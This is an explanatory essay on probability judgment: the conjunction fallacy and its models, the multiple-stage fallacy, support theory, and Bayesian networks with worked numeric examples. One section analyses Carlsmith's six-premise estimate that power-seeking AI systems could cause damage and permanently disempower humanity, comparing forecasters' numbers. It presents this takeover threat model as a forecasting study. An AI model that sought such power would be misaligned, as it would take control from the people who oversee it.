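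Asking for a frequency had an even larger effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of the 20 people in one experiment broke the rule, and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had already reduced errors on the health survey from 65% to 25% by replacing percentages with numbers out of 100 men. They thought counting people made it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

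Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the wording mattered more. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the *probability* that one of them, chosen at random, was a bank teller, 67% of participants made the error. When they left out the number 200 and asked how many women fitting the description were bank tellers, only 16% did. This is good evidence that giving the number doesn't itself reduce errors. But "how many of these women" still makes people think of a group, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Some of the improvement also came from asking for estimates instead of ranks, which reduced errors by about 30 percentage points in other studies.

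People may also err because they misunderstand the word "and". *Meaningless is better* (2024), a paper on language models, lists this among the proposed causes and credits the idea to Hertwig and colleagues (2008). Tversky and Kahneman had already tested a version of it with a question about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. They asked 93 people to suppose that Borg reached the next final, and 72% thought it more likely that he would lose the first set but win the match than that he would lose the first set. Another 56 people looked at possible sequences of won and lost sets and marked which statements each sequence fitted. Nearly all read the statements in the standard logical way, so the wording was evidently clear enough, although this was a different group doing an easier task.

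In a further test, people chose which sequence of colours they would bet on appearing when a die with four green and two red faces was rolled 20 times. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, but 65% of those playing for a real $25 chose the longer one. The question did not use the words "probable" or "and". Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that people may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order, which would make the longer option the better bet.

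Misunderstanding probably explains a good part of the 85% for Linda. It explains much less of the medical and forecasting results.

### Money and discussion

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the two-statement Linda problem to students in California. Some worked alone, and others could discuss it in pairs or threes before answering individually.

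| | No reward for the right answer | $4 for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% wrong | 33% wrong |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Their conclusion that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics seems too strong. The students who could win $4 also learned that the question had a correct answer, which may have led them to read "probable" mathematically, and they could compare the two statements directly. A forecaster who has written a detailed scenario usually has no shorter version to compare it with, and nobody to tell them that the question has a correct answer.

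Discussion also helped less than it could have, evidently because members who saw the logic didn't always persuade the others. If every group of three had found the answer when at least one member would have found it alone, the error rates would have been about 20% without the reward and 4% with it.

Charness and his co-authors also tested a version that left the word "single" out of Linda's description. This lowered the error rate for students working alone without a reward to 36%, nearly as large an improvement as the reward produced. The famous 85% is therefore a poor guide to how often people make this error in general.

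### Three models of the error

Representativeness doesn't predict the numerical probability people will give a conjunction, and it doesn't explain every error. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that joined a claim about Linda to a claim about an unrelated man called Bill. No single person could resemble such a conjunction, but people broke the conjunction rule just as often as in the standard problems. The probabilities of the single claims seemed to matter more than resemblance, and several models start from those probabilities.

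The first is **averaging**. In this model, people combine the two probabilities by taking a weighted average instead of multiplying, with more weight on the lower one:

estimate = *w* × lower probability + (1 − *w*) × higher probability

In an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, people gave one claim an average probability of 0.84 and another 0.21. The probability that both are true can't exceed 0.21, and would be about 0.18 if the claims were independent. But people gave the conjunction an average probability of 0.42, and 84% of them rated it as more probable than the less likely claim. Their average estimate is exactly the weighted average of the two probabilities with two thirds of the weight on the lower one (0.14 + 0.28 = 0.42).

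The second model is **probability theory plus noise**, which Costello and Watts developed. People recall examples and count how many fit the claim, but misread each example with a small probability *d*. Suppose someone recalls 100 women like Linda, of whom 5 are bank tellers and 4 are feminist bank tellers, and *d* is 0.05. On average, the person correctly counts 4.75 of the 5 bank tellers and wrongly counts 4.75 of the other 95 women, which gives an estimate of 0.095. In general,

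average estimate = (1 − 2*d*) × true probability + *d*

For feminist bank tellers, the formula gives 0.086. The averages still satisfy the conjunction rule, but they are so close that random variation will often reverse them in a single person's answers. But it can't reverse them more than half the time, and 85% of people broke the rule for Linda. Costello and Watts therefore assume that people misread conjunctions more often than single claims, because they have to check two things. If the error rate for conjunctions is 0.09, the average estimate for feminist bank tellers rises to 0.123, which is above the 0.095 for bank tellers. These two error rates best fitted an experiment in which people judged the proportions of coloured shapes.

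The third model is the **Bayesian sampler** of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*. Here people also recall or imagine a few examples, but they read them correctly and then adjust for having so few. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and hits it shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. The model starts with a prior over possible probabilities, which has the same effect as adding *β* imaginary successes and *β* imaginary failures to the count:

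estimate = (successes + *β*) / (examples + 2*β*)

With *β* = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The adjustment makes estimates from small samples more accurate on average if the prior is about right, but it also makes them incoherent. If the coconut is hit and falls in the one imagined throw, "hit and fell" gets 2/3 and "hit but didn't fall" gets 1/3. These add up to 1, but they should add up to the probability of a hit, which is estimated at 2/3.

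Conjunctions take more effort to check, so the model uses fewer examples for them. For Linda, eighteen examples give an average estimate of (0.9 + 1) / 20 = 0.095 for bank teller, and nine examples give (0.36 + 1) / 11 = 0.124 for feminist bank teller. These are almost the same as the noise model's results. Zhu and his co-authors show that for single claims and conjunctions, the two models give identical averages whenever *d* equals *β* / (examples + 2*β*).

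The last two models conflict with Tversky and Kahneman's view of what underlies the errors. The statistician Dennis Lindley had told them that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", and they doubted it. The noise model implies that Lindley was right, in which case it might be possible to recover a person's coherent probabilities by averaging many answers and reversing the distortion. If people judge by resemblance, there may be no such probabilities to recover.

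### Which patterns tell them apart

Any of these models can reproduce the Linda result. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that fitting a single conjunction fallacy does little to constrain a model. Patterns across many questions provide more useful evidence.

One such pattern is how much the error rate varies, from 7% to 84% across the 29 conjunctions in Fisk and Pidgeon's experiment. If people averaged, at least half of them should break the rule even with random variation, because an average is always above the lower probability. In the 7% case, people gave the two claims probabilities of 0.24 and 0.17 and gave the conjunction 0.08, which is lower than any average of the two. Averaging also can't explain why many people judge a conjunction more probable than *both* of its parts, as 48% did in one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a runner's times.

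The noise model matches the range of error rates well, with a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and actual rates. However, Costello and Watts let their program search for the underlying joint probability of each conjunction, which makes a good match easier. The model does worse on the size of the errors. When one claim was likely and the other unlikely, people's average estimate for the conjunction exceeded their estimate for the unlikely claim by 0.04 to 0.21. In the simulation, the gap was never more than 0.01. Averaging comes closer than the noise model to the gaps in people's estimates.

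The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict different estimates of conditional probabilities. Suppose a random day has a 0.10 probability of being icy, 0.10 of being frosty and 0.09 of being both, so the probability of ice given frost is 0.9. With *d* at 0.05, the sampler treats this like any other probability and gives an average estimate of 0.86. In the noise model, people pick out the frosty days and then count the icy ones among them. Almost a third of the days they pick out aren't frosty, so the estimate falls to about 0.60.

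Zhu and his co-authors asked 59 students about icy, frosty, "normal" and "typical" weather. They combined the answers into eight sums that should average zero under the noise model but not under the sampler. Seven of the sums differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best fitted the average answers of 40 students, while the noise model best fitted those of 18. When the researchers fitted the full spread of each person's answers, however, the sampler did better only if people used small samples. With larger samples allowed, the noise model did as well in this experiment and better in a second one. The noise model could also match the sampler's averages if it handled conditional probabilities in the same way.

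Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2025) challenge both models in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, where they propose a "quantum sequential sampler". This model uses the mathematics of quantum theory to represent how thinking about one claim changes a person's state of mind before they consider the next. Earlier quantum models assumed that people consider the more probable claim first. Someone who has just thought of Linda as a feminist might find it easier to believe that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. Those models ruled out judging a conjunction more probable than both its parts, which the new model allows because it adds noise to the answers.

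Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) describe the main test in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 1,451 Americans each gave 78 probabilities about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win. The quantum model consistently predicted their answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. One reason is that people's probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state didn't reliably add up to 1. Under the noise model and the sampler, they should add up to 1 on average, because the distortion raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other. GPT-5 also broke the conjunction rule on this task, but its probabilities for opposite outcomes almost always added up to 1.

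This is the largest test so far, but it covers only one kind of question, and Pothos helped develop the quantum model. In a separate comparison of the three models, Huang and Busemeyer found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made fewer errors. The quantum model fit this pattern best, though they also found limits to the model.

### Two claims, not hundreds

Almost all of these experiments use conjunctions of just two claims. Even the people who gave 78 probabilities about the election judged at most two states at a time. The conjunction rule is also a weak test for conjunctions of many claims, because their joint probability can be far below the upper limit the rule sets.

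If the models extend to longer conjunctions, the errors could be enormous. Twenty independent claims at 0.5 have a joint probability of about one in a million, but the average of their probabilities is 0.5. Someone who imagines eighteen examples, finds that none fits all twenty claims and adjusts as in the Bayesian sampler would say 0.05. The same person would probably also say 0.05 for forty such claims, whose joint probability is about a million times smaller, so these estimates would be useless for comparing two long descriptions. People who multiply the probabilities of many stages can instead end up with an estimate that is too low.

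But this is extrapolation, and people may treat a page of claims quite differently from a pair, perhaps by judging the overall story or looking for the weakest claim. Zhu and his co-authors do not settle how the number of examples changes as questions become more complex, and that number largely determines what their model predicts for a long bundle.

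## Does splitting a hypothesis into parts give a better estimate?

When a detailed story seems more likely than it should, an obvious remedy is to list its claims, estimate the probability of each and multiply. By the chain rule, the product is correct if each number is the probability of a claim given all the claims before it. But people can get all of those numbers wrong in the same direction, and multiplying them compounds the error.

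### Too likely as a story, too unlikely as a list

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about both errors. His essay *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences, is about stories that seem more likely than they are. It describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to provide federal support for unwed mothers *and* cut federal support to local governments than to provide federal support for unwed mothers. As in the Linda problem, the added detail suited the person, so it made an unlikely claim easier to believe.

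A short wiki entry, also called *Burdensome details*, gives a practical rule. Every detail in a story needs enough evidence to support it, but the details left out "can be summed over". On the football Saturday, for example, a story about rain and a wet road can leave out the match. The story's probability of 0.27 covers both possibilities, 0.18 with the match off and 0.09 with it on.

Yudkowsky's 2016 Facebook post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which people divide an outcome into stages, give each stage a probability, multiply, and get a number that is far too small. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which comes to about 2% for all six.

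By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only a 25% chance that he would pass both remaining stages.

One surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2% was too low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low number may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because it concerns what Silver should have expected if Trump got that far. But bettors in March knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages, so some of the gap may come from that extra information.

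### How the product becomes too small

Six stages at 0.6 each multiply to 0.047, while six at 0.9 multiply to 0.53, about eleven times as much. Yet many people would describe both 0.6 and 0.9 as "probably". The probability of a long chain therefore depends heavily on how close to 1 the probabilities of its stages are. Yudkowsky gives three reasons why people set these probabilities too low or misuse them.

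The most important mistake is that people estimate the probability of passing later stages without accounting for success in the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each of six stages with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.3. Before the race, the marginal probability of passing each stage is 0.6. But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, which raises the probability of passing the next stage.

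| Stage | Probability that the candidate is strong, given the stages passed so far | Probability of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 0.27, almost six times the product of the marginals, 0.047. The candidate's strength is a hidden common cause, so the stages are strongly related for someone who doesn't know it, but independent once they do.

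Forecasters can make this mistake even when they know the chain rule, as Silver surely did. Yudkowsky suggests that people change their minds less when they imagine Trump winning four stages than when they watch him do it. If a forecaster thinks four wins are very unlikely, they would also be evidence that the forecaster has misunderstood the race. It's hard to imagine being wrong in some unknown way and then make predictions on that basis.

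People also avoid probabilities near 1. The market price in March was consistent with an 80% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, especially to readers who had studied overconfidence. But a forecaster who won't go above 0.8 for any stage can make any outcome look improbable by adding stages. In a discussion of a similar estimate, one commenter imagined adding conditions like "and false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet", referring to a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe. Ten such conditions at 99% each lower the estimate by almost a tenth, although leaving them all out would seem normal.

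Finally, the outcome may not need every stage. Silver's last stage was an "Endgame" at the party convention, but as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes, Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a convention fight. Multiplying the stages gives the probability that all of them happen, which is lower than the probability of the outcome if there are other ways to reach it.

The chain rule is still correct, and several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy". One worried that the name blurs the difference between using stages and using them badly. Yudkowsky had ended the post by calling an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman had split the success of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) into about thirty steps. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and some readers thought Yudkowsky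 hadn't shown where the estimate went wrong.

Another commenter noted that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that did happen, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make the technology for revival more likely. The commenter argued that few people would adjust the probabilities of all the later steps for this.

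### Listing cases instead of stages

A hypothesis can also be split into cases, any one of which would make it true. "The match is off because of the weather" covers a flooded pitch, ice and high winds. Splitting a hypothesis this way tends to raise the estimate, whereas splitting it into stages tends to lower it.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is

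P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

The central assumption is that "unpacking" a description into its cases can increase its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. Suppose the evidence about the match stays the same, and "bad weather" and "some other reason" each start with a support of 2, which gives each a probability of 50%. If listing a flooded pitch, ice and high winds raises the support for bad weather to 3, its probability rises to 60%. If listing a sick referee and a broken-down team bus among the other reasons raises their support to 3 instead, the probability of bad weather falls to 40%.

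The best-known experiment asked about causes of death in the United States. Some people gave death from natural causes an average probability of 58%. Others judged the causes separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Together, these three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes", so the two estimates can't both be right.

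Tversky and Koehler call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. They found it was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. When there were only two possibilities, the judged probabilities added up to 1. Checking that a forecaster's probabilities for "yes" and "no" add up to 1 can therefore miss the problem.

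The theory allows either the shorter or the longer description to give the better estimate. People who hear only "natural causes" may forget some of them, and a list corrects that. But a list can also make people overestimate unlikely possibilities. If someone assigns 10% to each of ten independent routes to a disaster, the disaster's probability comes to 65%. If the real figure for each route is 2%, the correct answer is 18%. Someone who is reluctant to give very low probabilities can therefore make almost anything seem likely by listing enough routes.

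### Six premises about dangerous AI

The longest argument about this method concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results for humanity's future. He focused on "APS systems", which make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

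Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability conditional on all the premises before it. In 2023, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) estimated probabilities for the same premises, and Carlsmith published their results that year in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
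|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power if deployed are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
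| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. The product ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The twelve reviewers in Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), which he later expanded, disagreed far more. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but gave 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to the permanent loss of human power. The superforecasters were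 also more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Splitting the argument was useful even if the products are unreliable, because a single number from each person would have hidden these differences.

### The objection and the reply

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argued that splitting the hypothesis into stages had itself pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will give each about 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's report had a six-premise version and a three-premise version, and its estimate of 5% was close to the geometric mean of these two figures.

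The midpoint is weak evidence. Carlsmith's numbers run from 40% to 95%, with separate reasons for each. Six stages at about 61% each would give the same product, while three would give 23%. Yet Carlsmith's three-premise version also comes to about 5%, from 65%, 35% and 20%. This agreement doesn't show that the method is sound either, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent.

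Carlsmith also took some care to condition premises on earlier ones. He gave the fourth premise 65% partly because the second and third, if true, would mean that people were probably building dangerous systems that were tempting to use. He lowered his probability for the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35% in the shorter version, which doesn't first assume strong incentives.

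Soares's more persuasive objection was about particular premises. He thought that only a narrow range of ability would let a system cause a trillion dollars of damage but not take over the world, and that progress might jump past this range. If so, the fifth premise should be much closer to certain once the fourth is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering a change to the fifth premise for this reason. But the superforecasters gave the fifth premise only 5%, so not every careful forecaster would make this correction.

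The report had also restated the argument as a case for survival and got about 95%. Soares replied that this doesn't remove the bias. Humanity survives if *any* of the six premises fails, so moderate probabilities push the estimate of survival up towards 63 in 64. A real test would list things that must *all* go right for humanity to survive. Soares's example was at least twenty years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), which together give a 22.5% chance of survival.

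Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. That is a good reply, but it applies equally to the argument for catastrophe, and Carlsmith had already called his report's estimate a lower bound for the same reason. Someone who gave 5% to the catastrophe list and 22.5% to the survival list would still have to divide the remaining 72.5%, the futures that fit neither list, between catastrophe and survival. The two products don't determine that division, so reconciling them requires estimating what happens when some of the items are false.

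Carlsmith's main reply was that some arguments do depend on many things going a certain way. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the parts. Using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. The skill is in finding the argument's actual divisions. If a common cause connects several premises, Carlsmith thinks it should become a premise itself, with some allowance for the outcome happening without it. In Trump's case, that premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner.

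In the AI case, Carlsmith suggested two possible common causes, very rapid progress and a generally incompetent response from society. He also raised the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, which connects the premises through what we should believe rather than through causation. The difficulty of the technical problem may have little to do with when advanced AI arrives, but evidence that Yudkowsky was right about one could still make us trust his view of the other.

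### Multiplied and direct estimates compared

Some of the people who judged Carlsmith's premises also gave an overall estimate or said what they would have expected.

| | Six premises multiplied | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel, reviewer | 0.4% | "closer to a couple percent" |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewer | 44% | 65% |

The overall estimate is higher in each case, as the objection predicts. Garfinkel was surprised by the low product and thought the number of premises might have biased it somewhat downward, even if the argument does have many necessary parts. Soares reported a similar gap between two sets of quick estimates, 77% from three premises and 69% from six.

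These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. Kokotajlo raised the overall estimate partly because of worries about the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares expected the gap before calculating it. The superforecasters' gap could appear even if each forecaster was coherent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. The individual products are 18%, 18% and 4%, so their median is 18%.

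We also can't tell from a gap between the two estimates which one is better. The direct estimate might be the wrong one, perhaps because the overall story is vivid, and splitting is meant to correct that error.

### When splitting helps

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether splitting an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. They asked 280 people to estimate quantities with known values, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them, as one might estimate a country's yearly coffee consumption from its population and the average number of cups each person drinks a day. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. For other quantities, it often made the estimates worse.

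This fits how errors combine when estimates are multiplied. If each of six numbers is about 10% too high or too low at random, some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically off by about 25%. If every number is 10% too low, nothing cancels, and the product is 53% of the true value. A direct guess about a huge, unfamiliar quantity can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so multiplying six rough estimates is an improvement. A direct guess about something familiar may be more accurate than the product.

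The test was about quantities. Multiplying conditional probabilities is harder in one respect, because forecasters have to imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Evidence from forecasting tournaments doesn't settle whether using stages helps. A former Good Judgment Project forecaster recalled that the project's top forecasters used stages "all the time", in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook post that is quoted in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. The project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But its forecasters also had training and worked in teams, so these results can't show how much the stages contributed.

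The results of past forecasts can help correct a consistent bias. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work on automated forecasters, reports that adjusting their probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier results improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The same correction could in principle be applied to every stage of a chain, but most conditional forecasts about unlikely futures never get a result. For example, a forecast of what happens after a trillion dollars of AI damage can be scored only if the damage occurs.

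Splitting is therefore most useful when people know the parts better than the whole, for example from records of how often each stage succeeds once the previous one has succeeded. Keeping the number of stages small also helps. Kaufman's later cryonics model left out steps that were very likely to succeed and cut most of the probability given to unnamed "other" problems, which prevents many small doubts from adding up to a large one. Forecasters can also compare the product with a direct estimate and look for the reason if the two differ.

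When there is a common cause, it's better to work through its possibilities separately. For the candidate with six stages, this means calculating 0.9⁶ for a strong candidate and 0.3⁶ for a weak one, then weighting each by 0.5:

0.5 × 0.531 + 0.5 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.27

This gives the right answer without anyone having to imagine five successes and then estimate the probability of a sixth. But the forecaster has to know what the common cause is, how likely it is, and how it affects every stage.

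## What do Bayesian networks solve, and what if the dependencies are unknown?

A forecaster who knows the common cause behind several claims can write that knowledge down as a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which an arrow runs from one claim to another that depends on it directly. The claims with arrows into a claim are its parents, and no path of arrows may lead back to where it started. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false parents. The joint probability is the product of one entry from each table:

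P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the chain rule with every condition crossed out except the parents.

### A storm and four consequences

On another Saturday, the claims are that a storm passed overnight, a tree has fallen across the road, the power is out, the football match is off, and the bus is late. The storm directly affects the tree, the power and the match. The bus depends only on whether the tree is blocking the road.

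| Claim | Parent | If parent is true | If parent is false | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | none | – | – | 0.20 |
| Tree down | storm | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Power out | storm | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Match off | storm | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| Bus late | tree down | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 |

The network needs nine numbers, one for the storm and two for each of the other claims. The marginals in the last column follow from these. A full table for five claims needs 31 numbers, and the difference grows quickly with the number of claims. For a hundred claims with at most three parents each, the network needs at most 800 numbers, while a full table needs about 10³⁰.

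The probability that all five claims are true is

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.035

The network also gives posteriors. Suppose someone wakes up to find the power out and the bus late, and wants to know whether there was a storm. With a storm, the bus is late with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and without one the figure is 0.27. So

- storm, power out and bus late: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.0496
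- no storm, power out and bus late: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.0108

The posterior for the storm is 0.0496 / 0.0604, or about 0.82, up from a prior of 0.20.

### What a missing arrow claims

Five claims form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs have an arrow. The network needs fewer numbers than the full table only because the other six pairs have no arrow. The network for the earlier Saturday, with rain, a wet road and a cancelled match, has an arrow between every pair, so it needs as many numbers as its full table.

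Leaving out an arrow means assuming a conditional independence. Once we know whether a claim's parents are true, only learning about claims further down the arrows from it can change its probability. In the example, the fallen tree and the power cut are dependent, because learning that a tree fell raises the probability of a storm from 0.20 to 0.60, which raises the probability of a power cut from 0.12 to 0.26. But if we already know that there was a storm, learning that a tree fell doesn't change the probability of a power cut.

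That may well be false, because falling trees bring down power lines. Suppose that in a storm the power fails with probability 0.6 if the tree falls and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability of a power cut in a storm is still 0.4 and all five marginals are unchanged, but the joint probability of the five claims rises from 0.035 to 0.052. Somebody has to know whether the power line runs past the tree, because that can't be worked out from the nine numbers in the table.

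### Leaving out the storm

A missing common cause does more damage than a missing arrow. Imagine a forecaster who never thinks of the storm, but knows the exact marginal probability of each of the other four claims and how the bus depends on the tree. This forecaster's network has a single arrow, from the tree to the bus, and gives the four claims a joint probability of

0.20 × 0.12 × 0.24 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0052

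The correct figure adds the case with a storm to the case without one:

0.2 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0349

The forecaster's answer is too low by a factor of nearly seven, even though every marginal is right. The network also gives an uneventful morning a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.50, because it spreads the trouble over too many days.

The error grows with the number of claims. If ten more claims depend on the storm just as the match does, the correct joint probability falls only to 0.0037, because a storm that explains the first few claims also makes the rest likely. The forecaster multiplies by 0.24 ten more times and gets about 3 in a billion, which is too low by a factor of over a million.

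With good records, the forecaster could find the mistake. The tree comes down and the power fails on 5.2% of Saturdays, whereas independence predicts 2.4%, and a few years of records would probably show the difference. The forecaster could then correct the network by adding arrows between the tree, the power and the match, without including the storm, but with more claims this method requires far more numbers. Ten effects of one common cause need 21 numbers if the network includes the cause, and 1,023 if it doesn't. People who build networks therefore often add a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which explains why the observed claims are correlated. Claims about a future that will happen only once have no such records, so the forecaster has to think of the latent variable without data to suggest it.

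*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the explicit treatment of dependence as a main advantage of Bayesian networks. Its example is a cyberattack whose later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do. Simpler risk models often treat such stages as nearly independent. The paper also identifies three limits of Bayesian networks: the number of parameters, the computation needed to get answers, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

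### Claims with many parents

A claim's probability table doubles in length with every true-or-false parent. A claim with ten such parents needs 1,024 numbers, one for each combination of parent states, and no expert has ever seen most of those combinations. The table grows even faster when parents have more than two states. *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no variable with four three-state parents, whose table needs 3⁴ = 81 numbers (the paper incorrectly gives 27).

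A common shortcut is the noisy-OR model. It assumes that each cause, when present, produces the effect with its own probability, and that the causes succeed or fail independently of one another. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails. Suppose a storm alone would cancel the match with probability 0.8, a sick referee with 0.5, and a broken-down team bus with 0.9. Then a storm and a sick referee together give

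1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90

and all three give 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.99. Ten causes need ten numbers instead of 1,024, plus one more if the effect can occur without any of them.

Noisy-OR replaces a thousand judgments with the assumption that each cause acts independently, which can be badly wrong. If two medicines each cause a dangerous reaction in 1% of patients, noisy-OR gives about 2% for patients who take both. But if the medicines are poisonous in combination, the true figure could be close to 100%.

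### How hard are the calculations?

If a bundle assigns true or false to every variable in the network, its joint probability is a single product, however the arrows connect them. Questions that leave some variables open are harder because the answer is a sum over every combination of values those variables could take, and forty open variables have about a trillion combinations.

It is often possible, but not always, to avoid going through every combination. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) recounts Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore solve every NP-complete problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The proof turns a logical formula about many basic claims into a network by giving each basic claim a probability of 1/2 and adding a final claim that is true exactly when the formula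 is. The final claim has a probability above zero if and only if some combination of true and false basic claims makes the formula true, and finding out whether such a combination exists is an NP-complete problem.

Approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. This holds whether the answer must be within a fixed distance of the true probability or within a fixed factor of it. The distance must be below 1/2, since always answering 0.5 is never off by more than that. Randomised methods face the same difficulty unless fast ones exist for all NP problems, which complexity theorists doubt. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that approximating the probability within a fixed factor is harder still, as hard as counting the solutions to a puzzle instead of finding one.

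A small absolute error is easy to achieve when there are no observations to condition on. A computer can simulate 10,000 Saturdays from the tables, and the fraction in which the bundle comes true is usually within 0.01 of the bundle's probability. But if that probability is one in a million, the simulation will almost certainly return zero. Comparing two such bundles requires a small relative error, and no fast general method for achieving that is known.

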